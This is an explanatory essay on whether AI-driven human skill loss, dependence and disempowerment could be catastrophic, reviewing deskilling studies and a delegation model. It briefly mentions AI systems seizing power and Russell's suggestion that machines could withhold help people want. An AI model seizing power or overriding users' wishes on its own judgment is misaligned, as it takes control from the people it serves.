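# When human enfeeblement by AI would be catastrophic: skill loss, dependence and disempowerment

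## What are skill loss, dependence and disempowerment, and what would make them a catastrophe?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), enfeeblement means a general decline in human abilities because AI does the work that used to exercise them. People stay good at what they practise, and mostly they learn what they expect to need. If AI writes software, reads medical scans, plans harvests and drafts laws, fewer people have a reason to learn these skills, and those who already have them get out of practice. Researchers study enfeeblement as a large-scale risk from AI, alongside AI-built weapons and AI systems that seize power, but it could happen even if AI did exactly what people asked and did it well.

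Hardly anyone in a rich country can light a fire without matches or steer a boat by the stars, and few mind. People who think AI could make skill loss catastrophic need to identify a harm worse than the loss of old skills. They have suggested several, including helplessness when the machines stop, loss of control over the future, and the emptiness of a life with nothing to do. It matters which harm a writer means, because backup machines would help with the helplessness but not the emptiness.

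### Three conditions that can come apart

Skill loss means that people cannot do something unaided that they or earlier generations could do. This includes skills they never learned. For example, if teenagers all use calculators and none learns long division, the skill disappears as older people die, even though no one has forgotten it.

Long division is a good example of a skill that people can lose with little harm. Many adults who once learned the method would now struggle to divide 7,412 by 34 on paper, but forgetting it hasn't deprived them of a vote or a say at work. If every calculator vanished, textbooks would still explain the method, and a patient adult could probably relearn it in an evening.

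Dependence is different from skill loss. A person or a society depends on a machine if they would suffer serious harm when it stopped, because nothing could replace it in time. When a hospital loses power, its surgeons and nurses are as skilled as they were a minute earlier, but they can no longer do much of what they know how to do, because the ventilators, monitors, lights and blood fridges are off. Skill loss plays a small part, since surgeons once worked by daylight and modern ones don't practise that. But the hospital came to depend on electricity mainly by using it to do things that nobody could do before, such as dialysis.

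Hospitals keep diesel generators as a fallback, meaning something that can take over an essential task when the usual system stops. For a task that AI performs, the fallback might be trained people, a simpler machine or another AI. Two hospitals with equally good staff can differ greatly in how much they depend on the grid if one has a week's fuel for its generator and the other has none. Dependence varies with which substitutes are available and how long they can last, and people's knowledge is only one possible substitute.

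Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to decide what happens, whether or not they keep their skills. Capable citizens under a dictatorship are the standard example. The farmers can feed the country and the engineers can keep its trains running without any help from the dictator, but the citizens cannot choose their laws or remove him from power.

Delegation means handing a task or a decision to AI, and it is different from all three conditions. Similarly, someone who hires an accountant can still check the figures, fire the accountant and do the tax return alone next year. The share of work that people delegate can fall as well as rise. But delegation can lead to any of the three conditions. It can end the practice that maintained a skill (how often it does so has to be tested by experiment), it can make an old fallback not worth maintaining, and it can change who makes the decisions.

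The conditions can also worsen one another. A city whose engineers forget how to run the water supply by hand has lost a fallback, so it depends more heavily on the software that runs it. Whoever controls the software can then threaten the city. But these steps follow only if the engineers are slow to relearn, there is no second system, and somebody is willing to make the threat. An argument that people will lose control because they lose skills is incomplete until it establishes facts like these, which is the hard part.

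### Power to and power over

"Losing power" can mean two things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes "power over" from "power to", as political theorists have long done. One person has "power over" another to the extent that they can get the other to do things the other otherwise wouldn't. A person has "power to", in Bales's sense, to the extent that they can undertake a broad range of actions. He is most interested in the actions that go into building a good life.

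Power over someone does not necessarily harm them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He calls power domination only when it is illegitimate. He uses "incapacitation" for people losing the power to feed and house themselves, form friendships or build meaningful lives, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

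Disempowerment, in the sense of losing the ability to decide what happens, is closest to disenfranchisement. People lose their collective power to set their society's direction and to change it later. Skill loss reduces what individuals can do but doesn't determine who is in charge. Under a human dictator, most people have lost their say, but humanity as a whole has not, because a human still decides. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" only for a world that no human process steers, whether democratic or dictatorial, though the difference might not matter much to a dictator's citizens.

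Bales also describes a case in which people keep control of most of Earth's resources and go on building a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. People might then have all their skills and comforts but no say in most of what happens. He leaves somewhat open whether this should count as disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on how undesirable the situation would be.

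When AI gains power, humans necessarily lose some if that power is domination, but not if it is "power to", the ability to do things. Bales imagines a researcher who finds a cure for cancer and grows rich. The researcher can now do more, and so can the patients. Similarly, an AI that becomes better at medicine does not reduce doctors' abilities merely by improving. If doctors do get worse, something else must explain it, such as lack of practice or a collapse in the number of people who train. An argument about enfeeblement therefore has to identify a mechanism of this kind, and can't rely only on the fact that AI is gaining power.

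Bales's paper is mostly about AI systems that actively seize power and the conditions under which they could. But he mentions in passing another route, in which nobody seizes power. People use AI in more and more settings until the world becomes too complex for them to understand or meaningfully shape. This is much closer to what writers on enfeeblement have in mind.

### From Forster's Machine to a list of hazards

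The worry is older than computers. In *The Machine Stops*, the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagined humanity living underground, each person alone in a small room where a global Machine supplies food, clothing, air, music and lectures. The story opens on a woman in an armchair, described as a "swaddled lump of flesh". She is horrified that her son wants to see the surface of the Earth. He gets there, comes back, and foretells the end of the Machine. The Machine eventually breaks down, nobody understands it well enough to repair it, and the underground society dies with it.

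The story includes all three conditions, which is probably why people still cite it for such different purposes. The inhabitants have lost skills, and even the strength to walk any distance. They depend on the Machine for the air they breathe. They also don't govern themselves. Martin Kohn's (1996) summary, also titled *The Machine Stops*, describes a people whose "every need is met and every act controlled". A reader can take the story as a warning about breakdown, submission or a wasted life, and Forster doesn't say which of these caused the harm.

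The computer scientist Stuart Russell has done the most to bring Forster into the discussion of AI. Interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach* (2020), he listed nuclear war and the destruction of the habitable biosphere as disasters, and added a future in which most people live with very little autonomy, knowledge or learning. He emphasised people's need for purpose. In his reading of Forster, the trouble is already there while the Machine still works, because nobody has anything useful to do.

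In Russell's account, people could lose skills because they lost the incentive to learn. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings, which they had to do to keep everything from falling apart. Grades, honours and Nobel prizes grew up around that necessity. He argues that without it, the culture of learning might decay very quickly unless people act to preserve it. He offers this as a conjecture, and it could be wrong if people value learning even when it is no longer useful.

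Two years later, in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) described a possible future race of "lotus eaters", named after the people in Homer's *Odyssey* whose fruit made sailors forget about going home. He raises enfeeblement as something that could still go wrong even if researchers solve the technical problem of building AI that reliably serves human preferences. Well-designed machines might see the danger and withhold some help so that people have to exert themselves. In the interview he compared this to a parent who at some point refuses to tie a child's shoelaces. But exertion is tiring, and Russell sees a very slippery slope in that shortsighted people may prefer to build machines that are a little more helpful than the machines themselves would judge wise.

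In the same year, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) listed enfeeblement among eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that could contribute to existential risk, alongside hazards such as weaponization, deception and power-seeking. The one-paragraph entry describes a chain of events in which AI makes more and more human work faster and cheaper, and organizations hand control to AI systems to keep up. People may become economically irrelevant, and those whom AI displaces may find it hard to get back into their industries. People would then have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills. The result could be enfeeblement, less human flourishing and an undesirable world, and people would have less control of the future along the way.

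That entry covers at least four different outcomes: economic irrelevance, lost incentives to learn, reduced flourishing and reduced control. They need not occur together. A pensioner is economically irrelevant in the sense that no employer needs her work, yet she may be skilled, content and a regular voter. Amateurs still study chess, although computers long ago surpassed the best human players and very few people earn a living from the game, so people can keep learning without an economic incentive. Citizens of a mild autocracy may flourish in most respects but have no say in how they are governed. The entry groups these outcomes because cheap machine labour might produce all of them, which is reasonable for a list of hazards but less useful for working out which outcome would be the catastrophe.

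Hendrycks and Mazeika also describe the order of events in two opposite ways. In the entry, organizations cede control early, and people then lose the incentive to learn. Elsewhere in the same paper, people lose know-how because they delegate important functions, which leaves humanity unable to govern itself and completely dependent on machines, as in the film *WALL-E*. The right remedy depends on the order. Training and practice might preserve people's control if lost know-how is what threatens it, but more training won't restore that control if competition pushes people out of decisions while they are still competent.

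Enfeeblement also fits awkwardly in a list of hazards. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a rough equation in which risk grows with the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability, and shrinks with their ability to cope. A pandemic or a deceptive AI is plainly a hazard, but a population forgetting how to run its own affairs looks more like a fall in the ability to cope, which would make every other hazard on the list worse. Russell believes enfeeblement would also be a disaster in its own right, but that claim needs separate support.

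### How large and how lasting a loss must be

Most harm from skill loss or dependence would fall short of a global catastrophe. If a hospital's AI fails for a day, patients may die, which is terrible but local. A global catastrophe is very great harm across the world from which humanity could still recover, though definitions vary. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who speak loosely of risks that could do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". That phrase also covers harm from which humanity could not recover.

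Existential catastrophe is a much stricter notion. Bostrom (2013) defines it as either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction ...". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since extinction also destroys potential and Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something broader than one species. Ord divides existential catastrophes into three kinds: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form. If comfortable enfeeblement fits any of these, it is the unrecoverable dystopia.

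The bar for catastrophe is high. Ord explicitly excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be, because humanity could recover from them. Earth may stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. A thousand-year dark age would ruin dozens of generations, but it would take up only a thousandth of one percent of the next hundred million years. To qualify, a harm must be both large and permanent. If nobody ever did long division by hand again, the loss would be permanent but too small to count.

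Greaves gives the idea of a vast loss a more exact form. Let V be the expected value of the future as things stand, meaning the average over all the ways it might go, weighted by their probabilities. Let V(C) be its expected value if some event C were to happen, and V(X) its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × [V − V(X)],

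where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do for α and that 50% would also be reasonable.

Two people could agree on everything that would happen to an enfeebled humanity and still disagree about whether to call it an existential catastrophe. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 100 now and would be 0 after immediate extinction. A worldwide breakdown that kills many people but is over in a generation might leave 99, a loss far below the threshold. If a safe, idle, permanently dependent humanity would be worth 40, that 60% loss would be an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not with α at 90%. Ord's wording, that "very little remains" of humanity's potential, would probably exclude it too. Convergence Analysis would class a partial but lasting loss of this kind as a non-existential change of trajectory, which may still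 be very important.

The formula measures only the size of a loss, so a temporary loss can qualify. Greaves illustrates this with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment, then dies, and everything returns to normal. The suffering ends, but it could still be great enough to pass the threshold. Bostrom's definition excludes such cases with the word "permanent", and Ord intends to exclude them too. Greaves thinks there is good reason to follow them, because the real dangers that concern researchers would all make the whole of the future worse.

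"Permanent" has to include losses from which recovery is possible but very unlikely. Greaves describes a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of ever falling, and thinks that this slim hope shouldn't disqualify it. This matters for enfeeblement because people who have lost their skills could nearly always, in principle, learn them again. Greaves judges by how likely recovery is, so manuals for the lost skills would help little if no one was ever going to open them. Their potential would count as intact under a definition that measures it by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course. Greaves rejects that definition because many of the worst scenarios are bad precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow that course.

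An existential catastrophe also may not look like one when it happens. Ord compares a civilization that gets stuck far below its potential to a child whose parents choose not to educate it. Nobody suffers at the time, but the long-term outcome may still be catastrophic. It can also be hard to tell when the catastrophe occurs. In another of Greaves's cases, rebels keep hoping to overthrow a regime that advanced AI has secretly made unremovable. She would date the catastrophe to the takeover and treat its later discovery only as evidence. A slow decline in human competence could likewise pass its point of no return unnoticed, while most people were enjoying the convenience of AI.

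### Four arguments

Writers who call enfeeblement a catastrophe rely on one or more of these arguments, often without separating them.

- The fragility argument is that a society which cannot live without its AI would collapse if the AI failed.
- According to the lock-in argument, people who have lost their competence could no longer correct a bad course, and civilization would stay on it.
- The takeover argument holds that weakened people could not resist an AI, or a group using AI, that set out to seize power.
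- On the flourishing argument, skill and agency are so large a part of a good human life that losing them would be a catastrophe even if the machines never failed and nobody abused them.

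## Are people losing skills to AI, and do the skills come back?

All four arguments depend on the assumption that people who rely on AI become less able to manage without it. Researchers have tested this by giving people an AI tool and then taking it away. Those people often then do worse than people who never had the tool, but there are several possible reasons. A doctor may have lost a skill. A student may never have learned a method because the AI applied it for him. Or people may still know how to do something but put in less effort because they are used to having help.

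Writers on "deskilling" often merge these findings, although they have different consequences. Someone who has stopped trying could start again tomorrow, but someone who never learned algebra needs months of lessons. To show that a skill has declined, researchers have to compare people with their own earlier performance, while to show that people failed to learn, they have to compare them with others who learned without AI. Finding out whether a loss lasts requires withdrawing the AI and testing people again weeks or months later, which very few researchers have done.

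### Experienced doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can analyse the video live and mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with unaided ones from the three months after.

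The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before they had the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be small or large. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, which is somewhat reassuring because those are more dangerous.

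It is less clear that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took in more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Doctors with many more patients might have hurried. The clinic with the highest detection rate beforehand, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, as would be expected if its high rate over those three months had been luck.

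When using the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the tool was partly making up for a loss of skill it had caused. But the rate could also have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), went further by removing the AI altogether. It followed 13 doctors, who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one growth that looked 5 millimetres or larger, a rougher measure than the Polish one because no laboratory has to confirm what the growth is.

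The six experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last. The tool temporarily helped the less experienced doctors, but they neither lost skill nor clearly learned from it. On average, the unaided colonoscopies in the last phase took place four to six months after the AI-assisted ones, which makes this one of the few studies with a real gap before the retest.

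Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial can't confirm it, because nobody measured the Norwegian doctors' unaided performance during the months when they were using AI. Their skill may have dipped and recovered, or never dipped.

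The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. The less experienced doctors had been gaining experience for about two years, which might hide some decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection held up after AI arrived. A commentary on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal", but three years of practice may have offset a loss.

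In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning but relied on only one study of doctors losing unaided skill, the Polish study. Sánchez classes its finding as a "signal", meaning a result that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. The review's nine main studies do not include the Norwegian trial, which would have weakened the case for lasting decline. Experienced doctors who are used to AI may do worse on a day without it, but there is little reason yet to think that the effect persists after they stop using AI.

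### People learning something new

The evidence is firmer for people who are still learning, because researchers can assign them at random to work with or without AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics either without AI or with one of two tutors built on GPT-4. Students whose tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT got 48% better grades on the practice problems, but once the researchers took it away, they scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI.

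The 17% difference is relative to classmates who had practised unaided, so it doesn't mean that the students with the chatbot forgot 17% of their mathematics. They may well have known more at the end than at the start, but learned less than they could have. Bastani and colleagues found that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. It produced answers that they were supposed to practise working out themselves.

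Something similar can happen to professionals. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that they had not used before. Half were given an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Most of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so they were learning a new tool rather than how to program. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the group that had used AI scored 17% lower. That is a fairly large effect, about three quarters of a standard deviation, but the estimate is imprecise because the study was small.

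The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. The quiz covered reading code, finding bugs and understanding the library's main ideas, which are the skills needed to check AI-written code. People who learn a tool by letting AI use it may therefore struggle to notice the AI's mistakes.

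In other experiments, people have neither gained nor lost much skill. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who could do data-science tasks with AI but not once they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an "exoskeleton". These consultants had no data-science skills to lose, but a firm that mistook their assisted work for expertise would wrongly expect them to keep doing it if the tool failed.

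Assisted work can hide large differences in skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing on the site stops people from using AI, so someone who uses it to learn more and someone who uses it to avoid practice may submit equally good solutions. Yao linked these records to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The pattern is consistent with qualifying rounds that admit people who add AI to their practice and exclude those who replace practice with it. This evidence is indirect and comes from unusually keen programmers, but it suggests that as AI improves, employers and teachers can learn less about people's skill from their ordinary work.

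### People who stop trying

Some of the lost performance probably has little to do with knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems. Some had an assistant built on GPT-5 that already had the answers, which they could get by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Pay didn't depend on score and people could skip any problem, so skipping was a rough measure of giving up.

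In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% for people who had worked alone, and they skipped more. This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who failed most of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone without AI first, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment used reading comprehension, and the AI group again solved fewer problems (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%).

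Fifteen minutes is too short for adults to forget how to add fractions. Those who had used the AI may have missed a warm-up that the others got, or been annoyed at losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel like too much. They also think people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. If either effect built up over years of daily use, it could stop people from learning many other things. But the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, and they say they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

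One randomised trial, by André Barcaui (2025), found lasting deficits in undergraduates who had done coursework with AI. We would expect such deficits if the students had never learned the material, so the trial doesn't show that a loss of effort lasts.

Reduced effort might also explain the Polish colonoscopy result. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when an AI was also looking for growths, and suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and less focused. If so, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but were searching less carefully. They might recover quickly once they knew they had no AI help, which would fit the Norwegian result, but the patients they saw before then would still have had a less careful search.

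*Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous draft review, describes a four-month study of 54 people writing essays. In brain recordings, those who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone continued to show weaker signs of mental engagement. This result is hard to interpret because the sample was small and brain activity isn't a measure of how well anyone writes.

Some people say they can feel their skills slipping. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed that they felt dependent on AI. One programmer had noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Another participant said they had learned less because they had AI do their schoolwork.

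The researchers did not test anyone's abilities, and people can feel dependent on AI without facing serious harm if it stopped. The participants who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, but they typically disagreed strongly with the statement that they could not bear to lose access. They also scored low on existing questionnaires for AI dependence, which psychologists have mostly modelled on addiction. Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not measure what these users mean by dependence, which is handing over their learning and their decisions. If so, the survey is better evidence of how much young people delegate to AI than of what they can no longer do themselves.

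### Hints instead of answers

Several of the same experiments provide evidence that people can use AI without harming their skills. Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor that gave students hints rather than solutions. It raised their practice grades by 127%, even more than the other tutor did, and largely removed the harm to their later unaided work. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tutor taught students more than ordinary practice would have. The large gains during practice also show that assisted performance is a poor measure of learning.

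In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost exactly the same as people without AI. Those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints had done about equally well before the AI was available. But they chose how to use it, and people who ask for hints may be more determined to begin with.

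Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their programmers and sorted them into six ways of using AI. Those who just had AI write the code finished fastest, in under 20 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Those who had it write the code and then made sure they understood it took about 24 minutes and scored 86%. Those who repeatedly relied on AI to fix bugs did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. Each average comes from only a handful of people, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but spending a few extra minutes understanding the code seems to have raised scores a lot.

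AI can also teach people things they would not otherwise have learned. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference between the ChatGPT and human-tutor groups was not significant. High-school students of English learned more when interactive sessions with GPT-4 replaced their usual homework, according to *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024), but that trial covered only four classes.

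*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, describes a more recent trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. An AI model trained for teaching tutored students by chat, while expert human tutors supervised it and could revise its messages. The favourable result is therefore evidence for AI tutoring supervised by a good teacher, which is not how most teenagers use a chatbot at home.

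Experienced workers report learning from AI too. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI allowed them to do. About 37% described taking on work previously beyond their reach, and developers said they had picked up new skills. They may be right, but the programmers Shen and Tamkin studied also completed work that was new to them, and many understood little of it. Measuring how much the Microsoft developers had learned would require testing them without AI.

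Whether people lose skills to AI seems to depend on whether they still do the thinking. That makes skill loss partly a problem of design and habit, which is good news. But a tool that protects skill has to compete with tools that just give the answer, and it can't help people who use those instead. Most people in Liu and colleagues' experiment chose the answer when offered both, which is close to Russell's worry that people will prefer machines that are a little too helpful.

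### Pilots after decades of automation

AI assistants are too new for anyone to have studied their effects over a whole career, but autopilots are much older. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes research by Casner and Schooler on airline pilots who had spent years with automated cockpits and flew by hand for only a few minutes per flight. The pilots had kept their manual skills well, but their cognitive skills had suffered more, and 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness, which means knowing where the aircraft is and what it is doing.

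Park and colleagues attribute the difference to practice, since pilots still did some of the hand-flying while automation had taken over nearly all the cognitive work. If they are right, a few minutes of regular practice can preserve a skill for decades, and people may keep the visible part of a job while losing the ability to judge when to intervene. Alternatively, physical skills may last longer than mental ones however much people practise, as with riding a bicycle.

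The 38% figure is the share of pilots who failed. Park and colleagues treat it as the share of skill the average pilot lost when they fit a mathematical model of dependence to it, but it doesn't measure that, or how quickly the pilots would have improved with training. Aviation is also unusual because airlines regularly test pilots in simulators and so can notice and correct a decline, while few offices ever ask their staff to work for a day without software.

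### From individuals to whole occupations

All of these studies are about individuals doing one kind of task, mostly over minutes or months. The students in Bastani and colleagues' trial had four 90-minute sessions, according to Park and colleagues. A catastrophe would require whole occupations or societies to lose skills they could not do without, and the individual losses would not amount to that even if they were widespread. If every doctor in Poland found a fifth fewer adenomas without AI, more people would die of bowel cancer whenever the AI was off, but Poland would still have doctors who could perform and teach colonoscopies.

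Experiments of this kind also can't show what happens when no one is left who can do a task without AI, which is the fear about enfeeblement. Each one compares people who used AI with people who didn't, or with the same people before they had it, so someone can always still do the task.

As with long division, an occupation could reach that point because newcomers never learned the skill, even if no experienced worker got worse. If the concern is catastrophe, the students and programmers who failed to learn are therefore more worrying than the Polish doctors, who have had more attention. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, warns that AI can deprive younger workers of the chance to learn by working with experts. Janet Rafner, a management researcher, adds that unchecked deskilling could erode what organizations can do as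 well as what individuals know. These are informed opinions, but neither is backed by a measurement of an occupation that has lost its expertise this way.

The short experiments could overstate or understate long-term skill loss. People may adapt over several years, for instance by learning when to put the AI aside, and schools may start to test students unaided. But most of the trials gave people a chat assistant and left them to do at least some of the work. About 12% of the developers in Choudhuri's study already describe a new kind of job, building for and directing AI agents that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Someone who starts a career that way might get much less practice than anyone in these trials.

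## When can a society no longer relearn what it has lost?

A society can recover a skill that a whole generation lacks, as long as someone can still teach it and people have a reason to learn. Every child is born unable to read, for example, and most learn within a few years. The serious danger is a lasting loss of civilizational competence, the know-how that a society can put to use. Some of it is in people's heads, and the rest is in teams, institutions and records. If the last experts retire without training anyone, the records may not be enough to recover the skill.

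No society has yet lost an essential skill to AI, so researchers have mostly studied the danger with mathematical models. Three recent models produce quite different results on whether people would recover their knowledge after giving up AI, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

### Skill and delegation

Park and colleagues describe a population with two numbers between 0 and 1. H is human skill, where 1 means full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes over time according to

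dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The part before the minus sign describes learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so it includes (1 − D). They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε, usually 0.01, stands for schools and training, which let people with no skill start learning. The part after the minus sign describes forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more and have more skill to lose. The rates of learning and forgetting are α and β.

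Delegation follows a second equation,

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD],

where K is the AI's ability on the same scale as human skill. People hand over more work when AI outperforms them, and social pressure (δ) adds to this as others do the same. The two equations feed each other. People who delegate get worse, which widens the AI's lead and gives them more reason to delegate.

As long as K is below 1, a population can settle into either of two states: fully skilled people who delegate nothing, or people with no skill who delegate everything. Park and colleagues call the dependent state practically irreversible, and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

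### How long relearning takes

The equation for skill doesn't support such a strong claim. Suppose that people have lost all their skill (H = 0) and then stop using AI altogether (D = 0). The forgetting term disappears, and integrating what remains gives the time to reach any skill level h:

t = ln[(h + ε) / (ε(1 − h))] / [α(1 + ε)].

With ε at 0.01, the time to reach half of full competence is ln(102) / 1.01α, or about 4.6/α. Park and colleagues suggest a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α, which is more than twenty times as long. Their estimate would be right if people kept learning as slowly as they do at the start, but in this model learning speeds up as people gain skill, so most of the delay comes early.

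Park and colleagues set α to 0.05 in their simulations, which makes the recovery time about 92 time units, but they report roughly 2,000 in one place and 77.8 in another. The shorter figure matches the equation if people start with 1% of full competence rather than none. Making ε a hundred times smaller, to represent weaker schools and training, would only double the recovery time, to 9.2/α.

Recovery is also faster than decline with the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03). People who delegated everything would take about 146 time units to fall from 80% of full competence to 1%. If they then gave up AI, they would return to 80% in about 105 time units.

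In this model, skill loss is therefore permanent only if people keep delegating. If they delegate everything (D = 1), they get no practice and learn nothing, however good the schools are. And as long as the AI works better than they do, they have no practical reason to take tasks back. With the baseline values, a population that had lost all its skill would recover to about 41% of full competence if it did half its work unaided, but would stay below 1% if it did only a fifth.

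Recovery could also take too long to be useful. How long it takes depends on α and on the unit of time. Park and colleagues set α to 1.0 when they estimate rates of forgetting, using units of a practice session, a week or a month. Relearning half a skill would then take between five sessions and five months. Their simulations use an abstract step, so 92 steps would be less than two years if a step is a week, nearly eight years if a month, and most of a lifetime if a year. When they fit the model to school test scores, α is 0.013, and relearning half a skill would take about 350 years if the unit is a year.

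That last figure can't describe how fast people learn. The scores come from 15-year-olds, who all learned mathematics from nothing in about a decade. Children manage this because they have teachers who know the subject, and a society that had lost the subject would have no such teachers. The model represents that difference with a single number, ε, which nobody has measured.

### A threshold near 0.85

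Park and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 people over 200 time steps while varying the AI's ability, K. When K was below 0.80, people kept more than 80% of full competence. Average skill was 59% at a K of 0.85, 16% at 0.90 and under 5% at 0.95. The researchers put the threshold near 0.85, where skill falls most steeply, and it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the simulation's settings.

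Park and colleagues placed real systems on this scale by dividing AI scores by those of human experts on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 two years later. If the threshold is real and these tests are a fair measure, AI passed it years ago. Test scores probably overstate how well AI does real work, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, but AI has also improved since GPT-4.1.

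The equations have no threshold at 0.85. A population that starts with 95% of full competence and delegates 2% of its work stays skilled for every K below 1. The simulated people start at about 80% and delegate 10%, so an AI rated 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. This probably partly explains why the drop occurs where it does. Random variation between people also makes some of them dependent.

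Under the equations, complete dependence is inevitable when K reaches 1. But chess players have kept their skill, partly because the rules forbid them to delegate their moves.

In a simulation by Park and colleagues, people kept more skill when the AI sometimes failed, because each failure made them practise. With K at 0.9, skill settled at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346, 2.7 times as high, if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. But the simulation doesn't include any harm from these failures, and a real failure might kill people who depend on the AI.

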